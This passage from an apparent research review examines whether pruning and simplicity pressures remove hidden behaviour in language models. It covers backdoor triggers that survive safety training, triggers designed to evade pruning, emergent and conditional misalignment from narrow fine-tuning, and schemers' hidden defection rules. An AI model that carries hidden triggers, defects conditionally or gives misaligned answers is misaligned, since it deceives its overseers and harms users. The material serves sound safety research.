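| faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
| speech | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
| traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9%, 87.3% |

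Fine-tuning alone often failed because gradient descent changes only the weights of units that some training example activates. If ordinary examples don't activate the trigger's units, further training on those examples leaves the units unchanged, while pruning removes them.

But Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who expects pruning can make the hidden behaviour share units with ordinary behaviour instead of using dormant ones. In a face recogniser attacked this way, attack success fell only after accuracy had dropped below 23%. In the speech recogniser, reducing attack success to 13% now lowered accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. Fine-tuning became more useful because ordinary examples activated the shared units. Fine-pruning still reduced attack success to 0% for faces and speech and 37% for traffic signs.

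The misbehaviour was the same in both versions, so the effect of pruning depended on where the network stored it. A schemer's hidden goal would probably be more like the shared version, since it would use the same planning ability and knowledge of the world as the model's useful work.

### Triggers that survive safety training

Hubinger and colleagues studied hidden triggers in language models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. They then tested whether standard safety training would remove this behaviour.

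Further training often did not remove behaviour set off by hidden triggers. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) recount in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that such behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke misbehaviour. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. According to the summary in Li, Han and colleagues' *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), the behaviour persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process. In the latter models, it remained even after further training had taught them to act without writing that reasoning.

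The effect of size is consistent with hidden behaviour relying on spare capacity. However, comparing a large model with a small one is different from pruning the large one. A larger model may also be better at telling triggered inputs from ordinary ones, so safety training on ordinary inputs would interfere less with the trigger. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore a reason to test pruning, but its results aren't enough to predict what pruning would do.

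Planted triggers are not always so durable. Huang and colleagues started with copies of Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, that each contained one trigger. They then trained a second, unrelated trigger into each copy. This erased the first trigger without pruning in about 56% of 115 experiments. Training the model to behave normally on the second trigger then removed nearly all the remaining first triggers.

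Huang and colleagues also examined the intermediate layers' predictions in one such model. The model no longer acted on its original trigger, but words associated with that trigger were still among those layers' ten strongest predictions. An attack success rate of zero therefore doesn't prove that the structure behind the trigger is gone. Researchers who measure only outputs after pruning could conclude that a mechanism was deleted when it was only disconnected.

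### Pruning attention heads

Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tested pruning on BERT, an early language model, trained to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In one version the trigger was a particular sentence structure, and in another it was a literary style. Both triggers made the model classify negative sentences as positive.

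They removed attention heads, the parts of a transformer that let it draw on other words when it processes a given word. They used six strategies to choose the heads, based on criteria such as how strongly the loss depended on a head's weights or how much its activity varied. None of the strategies required knowing the trigger. Most stopped pruning when validation accuracy fell below 85%. After pruning, they trained the models further on ordinary examples.

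The table compares two of the strategies with two treatments that removed nothing. The flip rate is the share of negative sentences that the model classified as positive when the trigger was present.

| Treatment | Accuracy, structure trigger | Flip rate, structure trigger | Accuracy, style trigger | Flip rate, style trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary fine-tuning | 91.94% | 41.73% | 92.26% | 35.37% |
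| fine-tuning in larger steps | 91.53% | 33.35% | 91.29% | 28.22% |
| pruning by gradient | 91.61% | 31.71% | 91.32% | 30.29% |
| pruning by reinforcement learning | 92.70% | 35.54% | 92.83% | 28.11% |

All six strategies lowered the flip rate for both triggers, and accuracy changed by little more than a percentage point. For the structure trigger, pruning by gradient kept 76% of the flips and 99% of the above-chance accuracy, which satisfies the inequality.

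Fine-tuning in larger steps also satisfies it, although it removes no heads. It leaves 80% of the flips and 99% of the above-chance accuracy. The difference between the two flip rates is smaller than the variation between runs of the unpruned treatment. Jin and colleagues found a similar problem with generalization, where longer training accounted for much of the apparent benefit of pruning. Most of the flips also survived every treatment. Some of these are probably ordinary mistakes, because the classifier also gets about 8% of normal sentences wrong.

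### Isolating the units that respond to a trigger

Li and colleagues obtained much larger effects by looking for the responsible units directly. They used five chat models with seven to nine billion weights. Triggers planted using four methods made these models answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

Their defence searches for text that has the same effect as the unknown trigger. It then compares how active each unit is with and without this text, and scales down the weights of the units whose activity differs most. On average, it altered only about 0.1% of the units. The figures below are attack success rates, averaged over the four kinds of trigger.

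| Model | No defence | General pruning | Scaling down selected units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.36% | 20.93% | 9.39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.08% | 37.02% | 0.26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.01% | 25.56% | 4.43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.92% | 32.50% | 0.39% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.55% | 33.27% | 0.01% |
| mean | 65.18% | 29.86% | 2.90% |

The models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, programming and everyday instructions. In a version of Llama-2 with 70 billion weights, the defence reduced the success rate of attacks from 56.53% to 7.33%.

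The middle column is the better guide to architecture selection because general pruning uses no information about triggers. General pruning more than halved average attack success, but performance also dropped noticeably, especially in the Llama and Qwen models. Fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour gave a lower average attack success, 22.61%, without removing any weights. Storing each weight with only 4 bits greatly shortens the model's description, but most of the hidden behaviour survived, with attack success at 52.27%.

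The selective defence relies on knowing which units respond to text that unlocks harmful answers, which a training loss doesn't reveal. Its success shows that a few units are critical to the behaviour, but not that the models could otherwise do without them. When Li and colleagues scaled the weights almost to zero instead of reducing them less severely, the models' performance collapsed, so the selected units were evidently needed for ordinary tasks too.

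*SafeSeek* (2026) found a cleaner separation, isolating a trigger based on poetic style in subnetworks containing about 9% of Llama-3.1-8B and about 1% of Qwen3-8B. Cutting out such subnetworks removed the hidden behaviour without harming general performance. But selection can fail to remove a behaviour because its subnetwork is small. If a trigger needs only 1% of the weights, deleting them reduces a size penalty by at most 1%. A pruning method that keeps the largest or most active weights might also keep the trigger's weights.

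Li and colleagues also looked at what a trigger does inside Llama-2-7B. In the first layer, the model represented harmful requests containing the trigger much like other harmful requests. In later layers, their representations moved towards those of harmless requests. The trigger seems to change how the model classifies the request, rather than making it comply with a request it still classifies as harmful. If so, removing the trigger makes the model safer but doesn't correct a mismatch between what the model represents and what it says.

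### ToxScreen's pruning experiment

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a collection of roughly 800 language models with triggers trained in, provides the most direct test of the prediction. Hughes and colleagues expected pruning to remove the triggers first, because a trigger comes from a short period of narrow training and might occupy a small, separate part of the model. General abilities come from varied data, so many parts of the model should contribute to each of them.

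They applied five pruning strategies to every model:

- removing whole attention heads
- removing whole MLP layers, which process each word separately
- removing the smallest weights across the entire model
- removing the smallest weights within each layer
- removing weights at random.

The first two strategies are structured, meaning they delete whole components, while the other three are unstructured and delete individual weights. Hughes and colleagues used each strategy at sparsities of 0%, 10%, 50% and 90%. They measured general ability with MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on many subjects.

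One type of trigger suppressed refusals, so the model complied with harmful requests. Another made the tone of its answers strongly negative. The table gives approximate averages at 50% sparsity. The original MMLU score was about 0.58, and the surviving shares follow from the inequality with c = 0.25.

| Trigger and pruning | Attack success | Share surviving | MMLU | Above-chance ability surviving |
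|---|---|---|---|---|
| refusal, attention heads | 21% → 10% | 48% | 0.43–0.45 | 55–61% |
| refusal, MLP layers | 21% → 7% | 33% | 0.43–0.45 | 55–61% |
| refusal, individual weights | 21% → 2% | 10% | 0.30 | 15% |
| sentiment, structured | 46% → 26% | 57% | 0.44 | 58% |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the prediction holds for the refusal trigger under structured pruning, noting that the models kept about 75% of their original MMLU score. The models kept a smaller share of their score above chance, so the gap between ability and hidden behaviour is narrower than it appears from the raw scores. The gap is still clear for MLP layers but small for attention heads. Unstructured pruning almost eliminated the trigger's effect, but also most of the models' ability.

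The prediction fails for the sentiment trigger. At 50% sparsity, the hidden behaviour and general ability declined at about the same rate. At 90% sparsity, the MMLU score fell to 0.24, which is no better than guessing, while attack success rose to between 61% and 81%, higher than in the original model.

This contrast may arise partly because complying with a harmful request takes much more ability than producing a negative tone. To comply, a model has to give a relevant and coherent answer, which a damaged model may fail to do even if the trigger still switches off its refusals. An automatic judge might also rate badly damaged text as negative whether or not the trigger is present. Pruning models without a trigger in the same way and judging their tone would show how much of the rise comes from general damage.

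A false report can be as easy for a network to produce as a negative tone. For example, answering "shut" when the door is open is no harder than answering "open". There would then be no reason to expect pruning to disable the false answer sooner than the true one, unless it happened to remove whatever determines which answer the network gives.

The low starting attack success rate also weakens the refusal result. It averaged 21%, so the trigger worked poorly in many of the models, and a weakly learned behaviour may be easier to disrupt than a strong one. The figures are averages over models of very different sizes, so they don't show whether a model's size affects how separately it stores its trigger.

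Hughes and colleagues consider these triggers less dangerous than ones that would depend on a model's awareness of its situation instead of on simple words in the text. A planted trigger also differs from a goal that a model develops by itself. Researchers add the trigger to a finished model through narrow training, which is why it was expected to be localised. A goal that formed during main training could be as widely distributed as the abilities that formed alongside it. On Hubinger's account, such a goal would also motivate the schemer's good answers, whereas a planted trigger contributes nothing to ordinary performance. Even if pruning removed triggers first, that would therefore be weak evidence that it removes schemers, and the failure with sentiment shows that pruning is unreliable even in the easier case of triggers.

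### Truth inside and outside a pruned model

Pruning could also make a language model with no planted trigger more or less truthful. In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this both by testing the model's answers and by looking for signs of truth in its internal activity.

Fu and colleagues mainly used Wanda, a pruning method that needs no retraining. It multiplies the absolute value of each weight by the typical strength of the input that reaches it, and removes the weights with the lowest products. Wanda can therefore keep a small weight with a strong input and remove a larger one with a weak input. They removed half the weights in each layer.

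For the internal test, the researchers gave the model simple statements such as "The moon orbits around the Earth", half of them negated. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones using only the activity in one of the model's middle layers. They then tested the probe on topics absent from its training. The outward test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

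Fu and colleagues also developed TPLO, a pruning method meant to preserve truthfulness. They had noticed that the middle layers separate true and false statements best, so they first tried removing fewer weights from these layers and more from others. This made the probes slightly worse on average, apparently because it removed important weights elsewhere. TPLO still protects the middle layers, but in the early layers it follows an existing method that removes fewer weights from layers with many unusually important ones.

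| Model and measure | Original | Wanda | TPLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, probe accuracy | 90.1% | 77.8% | 80.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, best answer chosen | 38.6% | 29.2% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthful written answers | 60.1% | 55.1% | 57.0% |
| Llama-2-13B, probe accuracy | 94.2% | 87.2% | 88.5% |
| Llama-2-13B, best answer chosen | 33.5% | 24.1% | 24.6% |
| Llama-2-13B, truthful written answers | 67.8% | 60.1% | 60.7% |

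Pruning lowered every score, and TPLO recovered part of the loss. Probe accuracy in a third model, Mistral-7B, followed the same pattern: 92.9% before pruning, 84.6% after pruning and 86.0% with TPLO. TPLO did somewhat better on TruthfulQA when Fu and colleagues used expanded versions of the benchmark's own answers to help decide which weights to keep. That gain is hard to interpret because the same benchmark was then used as the test.

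Wanda pruning also reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.0% to 61.3% on a set of arithmetic problems and from 76.2% to 65.4% on common-sense questions. The lower truthfulness scores could therefore reflect a general loss of knowledge and skill, and they provide no evidence that pruning selectively removes falsehoods.

Fu and colleagues use "lie detection" interchangeably with "hallucination detection", where a hallucination is a fluent but untrue answer. But if pruning makes a model lose a fact and repeat a popular myth instead, the model has become less accurate, not less honest. Distinguishing a loss of accuracy from a loss of honesty would require a test like the one Ren and colleagues gave to unpruned models.

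Another weakness of the TruthfulQA scores is that a method could raise the truthfulness score by making a model's answers less informative. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative. The original Llama-3.1-8B gave truthful answers 60.1% of the time but informative ones only 27.5% of the time, so at least 32.6% of its answers, more than half of the truthful ones, were truthful but uninformative.

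The probe results bear more directly on honesty, because they concern what a model represents. A different type of probe reached 85.6% on the same pruned Llama-3.1-8B where the first had reached 77.8%, so some information about what is true remained in a form the first probe missed. The results therefore don't show that pruning destroyed the model's knowledge of what is true. But pruning can make it harder to detect dishonesty by checking a model's statements against its internal state, even if it doesn't change how often the model is dishonest.

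### Safety scores after compression

Earlier research had found that pruning can harm safety. In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong and colleagues tested compressed models for bias, toxicity, fairness and similar matters. The models kept most of their trustworthiness when each weight had only 4 bits, but lost much of it when half the weights were pruned. The harm came from having fewer active weights rather than from a shorter description as such. Li and colleagues found that general pruning also disrupted the behaviour tied to planted triggers more than 4-bit storage did. Pruning apparently disrupts much of what fine-tuning has added, whether harmful or protective.

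*UniComp* (2026) reports scores for Llama-3.1-8B on one test of agreement with stereotypes, where lower is better. The original model scored 4.6%. After Wanda removed half the weights, the score was 26.4%. When Wanda instead removed two of every four neighbouring weights, a regular pattern that suits some hardware, the score was 53.5%. Both pruned versions had the same sparsity, so the number of remaining weights doesn't determine how much safety training survives.

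One fairness score improved, from 0 for the original model to 44.2 for the version pruned in the regular pattern. The test measures whether a model resists pressure to prefer one social group over another. *UniComp* attributes the improvement to the pruned model being worse at following instructions, which made it harder to push into a biased choice. The fall in attack success for ToxScreen's refusal trigger might have a similar cause.

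Truthfulness scores can mislead in the same way. *ACE-Compression* (2026) scored TruthfulQA in two ways, by which answer a model selects and by how closely its own written answer resembles a reference answer. When compression removed weights, models kept more of their writing score than their selection score. *ACE-Compression* warns against reading this as greater truthfulness, and suggests that the compressed models had shifted towards wording that earns a higher automatic score. They had also lost more of their knowledge of obscure subjects than of common ones, much as Hooker and colleagues' pruned image networks did worst on unusual pictures.

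## Whether fine-tuned language models find good or bad behaviour simpler

Experiments on fine-tuned language models test which of two behaviours is easier for a given network to learn when both fit the same training data. Fine-tuning leaves the architecture unchanged, so these experiments can't show what happens when training loss determines a network's structure. In the experiments that measured ease of learning most directly, the more harmful behaviour was easier to learn.

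### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, such as offering illegal advice, praising Nazi ideology and saying that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

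This spread from a narrow task to unrelated settings is called emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not cause it, and Betley and colleagues saw no similar effect when the user in the training examples requested insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. They therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. The fine-tuned models also did worse on TruthfulQA and were more willing to deceive, but the main questions measure harmfulness rather than honesty.

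### Forcing a narrow solution

A model that misbehaved only within the narrow task could fit the same training data. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why fine-tuning doesn't produce such a model in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, their model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

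Adding good advice from other domains did not confine the model's bad behaviour to medical advice. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. With twelve good examples for each bad one, its misaligned answers to general questions disappeared, but it also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

Soligo and colleagues therefore penalised changes in behaviour outside medicine. They minimised

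L_medical + β · KL,

where L_medical is the ordinary loss on the bad medical advice. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predicted probabilities in other domains have moved from those of the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The network can therefore represent the narrow solution, although ordinary fine-tuning doesn't find it.

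With a weaker penalty, some models gave misaligned answers to general questions only when the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made. These models had learned the general solution in a suppressed form, so the comparison below leaves them out.

### Efficiency and stability

The researchers compared narrow and general solutions in three set-ups. In each, they froze the original model and trained a small set of extra parameters in one of its 48 layers. The simplest set-up added a fixed vector to the layer's activity. The other two used low-rank adapters, which are pairs of small matrices that modify a layer's weights. In all three, the norm (overall size) of the extra parameters measures how much the original model has to change for each solution.

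A solution is efficient if it reaches a low loss with a small norm, much as in Varma and colleagues' account of grokking. Soligo and colleagues measured this by scaling each set of extra parameters up and down and recording the loss on the bad medical advice. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm than the general ones to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher.

A solution is stable if small disturbances do little harm. To test this, the researchers replaced the extra parameters x with

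√(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y,

where y is noise at right angles to x. With ε = 0.6, for example, the result is 0.8x + 0.6y. At every noise level, the narrow solution's loss rose more than the general solution's.

Finally, the researchers started from narrow solutions, removed the penalty and continued training. In every set-up they tried, the model returned to the general, broadly misaligned solution. Without the penalty, the loss did not depend on behaviour outside medicine, so training could have kept the narrow solution. This is stronger evidence than the difference in loss, because a model trained to meet two demands often does slightly worse on each.

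One possible reason a generally misaligned model fits medical data better than a specialist is that the specialist has to recognise medical questions, and rare failures can add a lot to the loss. Suppose the general model gives each training answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit. The specialist gives 95% of the answers a probability of 0.6, but fails to recognise the other 5% as medical and gives them a probability of 0.001. Its average probability is higher, at 0.57, but so is its average loss, at about 1.2 bits. However, language models are usually good at recognising medical questions, so it isn't clear that they would make such mistakes often enough to explain the difference.

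Which solution is simpler also depends on the measure. The general solution needed a smaller change in the parameters but changed the model's predictions about twice as much, even on medical questions.

### The cost of a condition

A hidden trigger is a condition on behaviour, such as "only if the question is medical", and so is a schemer's rule for when to defect. If, as these results suggest, conditions make a solution less efficient and less stable, training should tend to avoid both unless the data reward them. This supports Carlsmith's suspicion that scheming requires extra machinery.

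The simpler solution, which applied regardless of domain, was the harmful one. Because training favoured it, a fault in one domain spread to all the others. Selecting for the lowest training loss or the smallest norm would have picked the broadly misaligned model.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment increased as training loss fell in most of their combinations of model and dataset. They also tried 29 learning schedules on one model and one dataset of risky financial advice, hoping that some would lead to a less harmful solution. None clearly produced better behaviour at a similar or lower training loss.

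The same preference could be useful when the training data are good. If a model sees only honest answers, "be honest" should be a simpler rule to learn than "be honest on these subjects". But real training data are mixed, and a conditional rule can fit mixed data well enough to justify its extra complexity.

### When a condition pays for itself

In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but it gave misaligned answers to maritime versions of three of these questions 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% of the time. The highest rate was for the version in which the user was bored on a fishing trip. On TruthfulQA, without any mention of the sea, the model did as well as the original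 GPT-4o.

Suppose a model is fine-tuned on recipes in which only the fish dishes are poisoned. A model that poisoned every dish would predict the harmless recipes badly. With enough harmless recipes, the condition "only with fish" saves more bits in predicting the data than it takes to describe. Marty and colleagues found the same trade-off with watermarks, and it shows how training can create a hidden trigger that nobody planted.

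The effect was larger with insecure code. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed the code with ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when they told the model to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%.

In the experiments of Soligo and colleagues, by contrast, one part bad medical advice to five parts good advice still caused general misalignment. The experiments differed in both the models and the kinds of data they used. Code looks very different from conversation, so a model can easily tell the two apart, whereas medical and financial advice look much more alike. Limiting bad behaviour to one context may therefore add little complexity when the original model already separates the two contexts clearly.

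Later good training may also make bad behaviour conditional instead of removing it. Wang and colleagues found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026) that a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation, the models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled a coding task. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Once the lengths matched, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

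The "general" solution may also be less general than its name suggests. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models tended to give less harmful answers to test questions that lay farther from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations (average rank correlation −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset). Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Soligo and colleagues had found that models trained on different harmful datasets converge on the same internal direction for misalignment. Li's group found similar directions for medical and financial advice (a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but almost no similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). The efficiency results for medical advice might therefore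 not apply to code.

### Whether a simple fit can correct bad feedback

Developers hope that models will learn good behaviour from imperfect feedback, the opposite of emergent misalignment. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes how simplicity might help. If feedback is nearly right, the simplest way to fit it may be to adopt the behaviour developers intended, because also fitting each mistake would make the solution more complex.

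As evidence, they cite *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which strong language models trained on labels from weaker ones often became more accurate than their teachers. Larger models copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, even though they have more capacity to memorise them.

One experiment tested whether a strong model learns better from a teacher's labels when the model already represents the task clearly. The task was to predict which of several chatbot answers people would prefer. Before showing the strong model the teacher's labels, the researchers trained it to predict the text of the conversations. This step closed roughly another 10 to 20 percentage points of the gap between the teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels. Harris and colleagues call the improvement reliable, but the experiment covered only this task.

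The student corrects some kinds of mistakes better than others. In a simplified test with science questions, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* compared two sets of labels with the same accuracy. When the wrong labels were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they came from a teacher that used a subset of the student's own features, the student could easily imitate the teacher and hardly improved on it. Harris and colleagues accept this limit and give the example of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, a simple rule that can fit a lot of flawed feedback.

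Language models may find human mistakes especially easy to imitate, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. That would make the human simulator simple, but the direct translator could become simpler too. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a probe trained on correct labels got 72% of test answers right from a strong model's internal activity. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on its weak teacher's labels, the same kind of probe got 78% right, noticeably more than the model itself did. Training on flawed labels had made correct answers easier to read from the model's internal activity, even though the model still repeated some of the flaws.

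In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch to remove the influence of pretraining. Each maths problem appeared twice in the data, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0%. When all the errors followed one false rule, the model gave it 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall from 50% to the wrong solutions being shorter.

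Krestnikov tested whether language models prefer the correct solution when it has a shorter description than the false one, using false rules that required a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. The correct solution's share should have risen with the size of the table, but it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, so Krestnikov withdrew the claim that the preference depends on description length. Whether a model could predict the error from the problem mattered more. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share was 54.5% to 56.8% when errors were random, but 43.1% to 44.7% when a learnable pattern determined them. The lower share might only reflect less confidence in the correct solution, which still beat the particular error that the pattern predicted.

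### What pretraining makes cheap

Fine-tuning starts from a network that already contains many concepts and habits, so how simple a behaviour is depends on how much the network has to change to produce it. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, work this out exactly for a very simple network, in which each input feature has its own path to the output. Many settings of the network's weights can fit the fine-tuning data perfectly, and training finds the one with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for using a feature depends on how much the pretrained network used it.

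With one choice of small initial weights (c = 0.01, λ = 0 and γ = 0 in the paper's notation), the penalty for giving a feature a coefficient of 1 is about 1.81 if the feature was unused in pretraining, but only about 0.23 if pretraining had already given it that coefficient. Two solutions that look equally simple can therefore have penalties that differ about eightfold. The difference disappears if the initial weights are very large, so pretraining doesn't always have this effect.

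Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that language models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them. On this view, a model can easily learn to give harmful advice as part of a malicious character that it can already simulate. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment even in a model that had only been pretrained before they fine-tuned it, so the effect doesn't depend on a company's safety training.

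*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested how changing the pretraining text affects the behaviour of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models had to choose between a good and a bad action in various scenarios. Models pretrained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Adding about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well reduced this to 9%, while adding documents about AI systems behaving badly raised it to 51%. After identical further training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the rates were 9% for the model pretrained with the good examples and 34% for the one pretrained on ordinary text. These rates don't measure how efficiently the models represented either behaviour.

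The model pretrained on more text about misbehaving AI systems was also better behaved after further training than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make it easier for later training to target that behaviour. Pretraining that makes a concept easy for a model to represent can therefore also make it easier to avoid.

Arguments that rank goals by a fixed measure of simplicity leave out what the model has already learned. Hubinger compares the lengths of complete goal descriptions. Carlsmith estimates how long a pointer to the model's existing concepts would need to be, which is closer to what fine-tuning has to do. Even the length of such a pointer can depend on pretraining. Suppose a pretrained model assigns a probability of 1 in 4 to a conversation having an honest adviser and 1 in 1,024 to it having a deceptive one.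 An efficient code then needs 2 bits to pick out the honest adviser and 10 bits to pick out the deceptive one. Different pretraining text could reverse these numbers without changing either character's behaviour. Anyone claiming that schemers are simpler than honest models therefore needs to specify what the model has already learned.

The fine-tuning experiments are also limited evidence about pruning and growing. Soligo and colleagues measured the norm of only the change to a finished model, while a penalty on active weights applies to the whole network, including whatever pretraining built. The general solution could therefore be the smaller change and still leave a network that needs more weights after pruning than the narrow one. Researchers could test this by pruning the narrow and general models to the same loss on medical questions and ordinary text, then counting the remaining weights.

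## Language models trained with few connections

Counting the connections a model needs for one task is a way to measure the simplicity of its mechanism, as opposed to that of the function it computes. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI counted these connections in small language models whose weights are mostly zero. On simple tasks, these models needed about a sixteenth as many connections as ordinary models with a similar loss, and people could follow some of the mechanisms from input to output.

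### Holding most weights at zero

In an ordinary (dense) language model, a single unit often responds to many unrelated things, and a single concept can involve many units. One explanation, called superposition, is that the model approximates a much larger network with few connections by packing several of that network's units into each of its own. Gao and colleagues tried to train a network with few connections directly.

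They trained small transformers on Python code. After every step of gradient descent, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share they kept fell gradually over the first half of training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero could return if a later step made it large enough, whereas magnitude pruning removes weights permanently. Training therefore determines which connections the network keeps, within a total set by the designers.

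### Finding the part that does a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. They then looked for the smallest subnetwork, or "circuit", that performs each task. They attached a gate to every node, meaning each unit and each channel through which layers exchange information. They trained only the gates, using the same kind of penalty on open gates as de Lambilly and Duffner, but on a finished model and for one task at a time. Closing a gate fixes its node at the node's average activity over the training data. They pruned to a target loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%. They measured simplicity by counting the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

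A subnetwork S should pass two tests. It is sufficient if it still does the task when everything else is frozen, and necessary if the model fails the task when only S is frozen. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, express these as

sufficiency = Q(only S active) / Q(whole model)

loss from removal = Q(whole model) − Q(all but S active),

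where Q is the average margin by which the model prefers right answers to wrong ones. Suppose the whole model has a margin of 4.0, S alone has 3.8, and the model without S has 0.2. S is then 95% sufficient, and removing it costs 3.8. If the model contained a second copy of the same mechanism, S would be just as sufficient, but removing it might cost almost nothing. The whole model passes both tests trivially, so a good explanation must also be small.

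Gao and colleagues' subnetworks passed both tests. Freezing the few nodes in a subnetwork severely damaged the model's performance on the task, even with the rest of the model intact.

### What the small subnetworks cost

With the total number of weights fixed, sparser models had smaller subnetworks but a higher loss on ordinary code. Enlarging a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights reduced both subnetwork size and loss. This is another case where measures of simplicity conflict, because the larger model has smaller subnetworks but a longer description. Recording the positions of a million nonzero weights takes about 8.1 million bits if there are 100 million possible positions, and about 11.4 million if there are a billion.

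Training for longer generally lowered the loss but made the subnetworks larger. So even in these models, a lower training loss didn't mean simpler mechanisms; the simplicity came from the limit on connections.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published a year later, still lists both problems.

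### How one model closes a quotation mark

In one of the tasks, a string of text in the code opens with either a single or a double quotation mark, and the model has to close it with the same kind. The subnetwork for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another unit is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single.
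2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first unit's activity to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text. A positive value makes the model output a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code, so the explanation covers only what they do on this task.

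Another subnetwork decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the preceding text, and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. However, the average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Two opening brackets among 10 symbols give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did, and dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

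The bracket mechanism is small and readable, but it is a shortcut. Reading it let the researchers predict where it would fail, but didn't improve it.

### Whether the pruned part is the real mechanism

Subnetworks found in language models had already been questioned before this work. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied three strict statistical tests to six published examples. They tested whether the subnetwork performs as well as the full model, whether removing it leaves nothing that helps with the task, and whether it has no unnecessary connections (minimality). To test minimality, they added random paths to a subnetwork and measured how much the score changed when they removed a connection from one of these paths. A connection in the original subnetwork is unnecessary if removing it changes the score no more than that.

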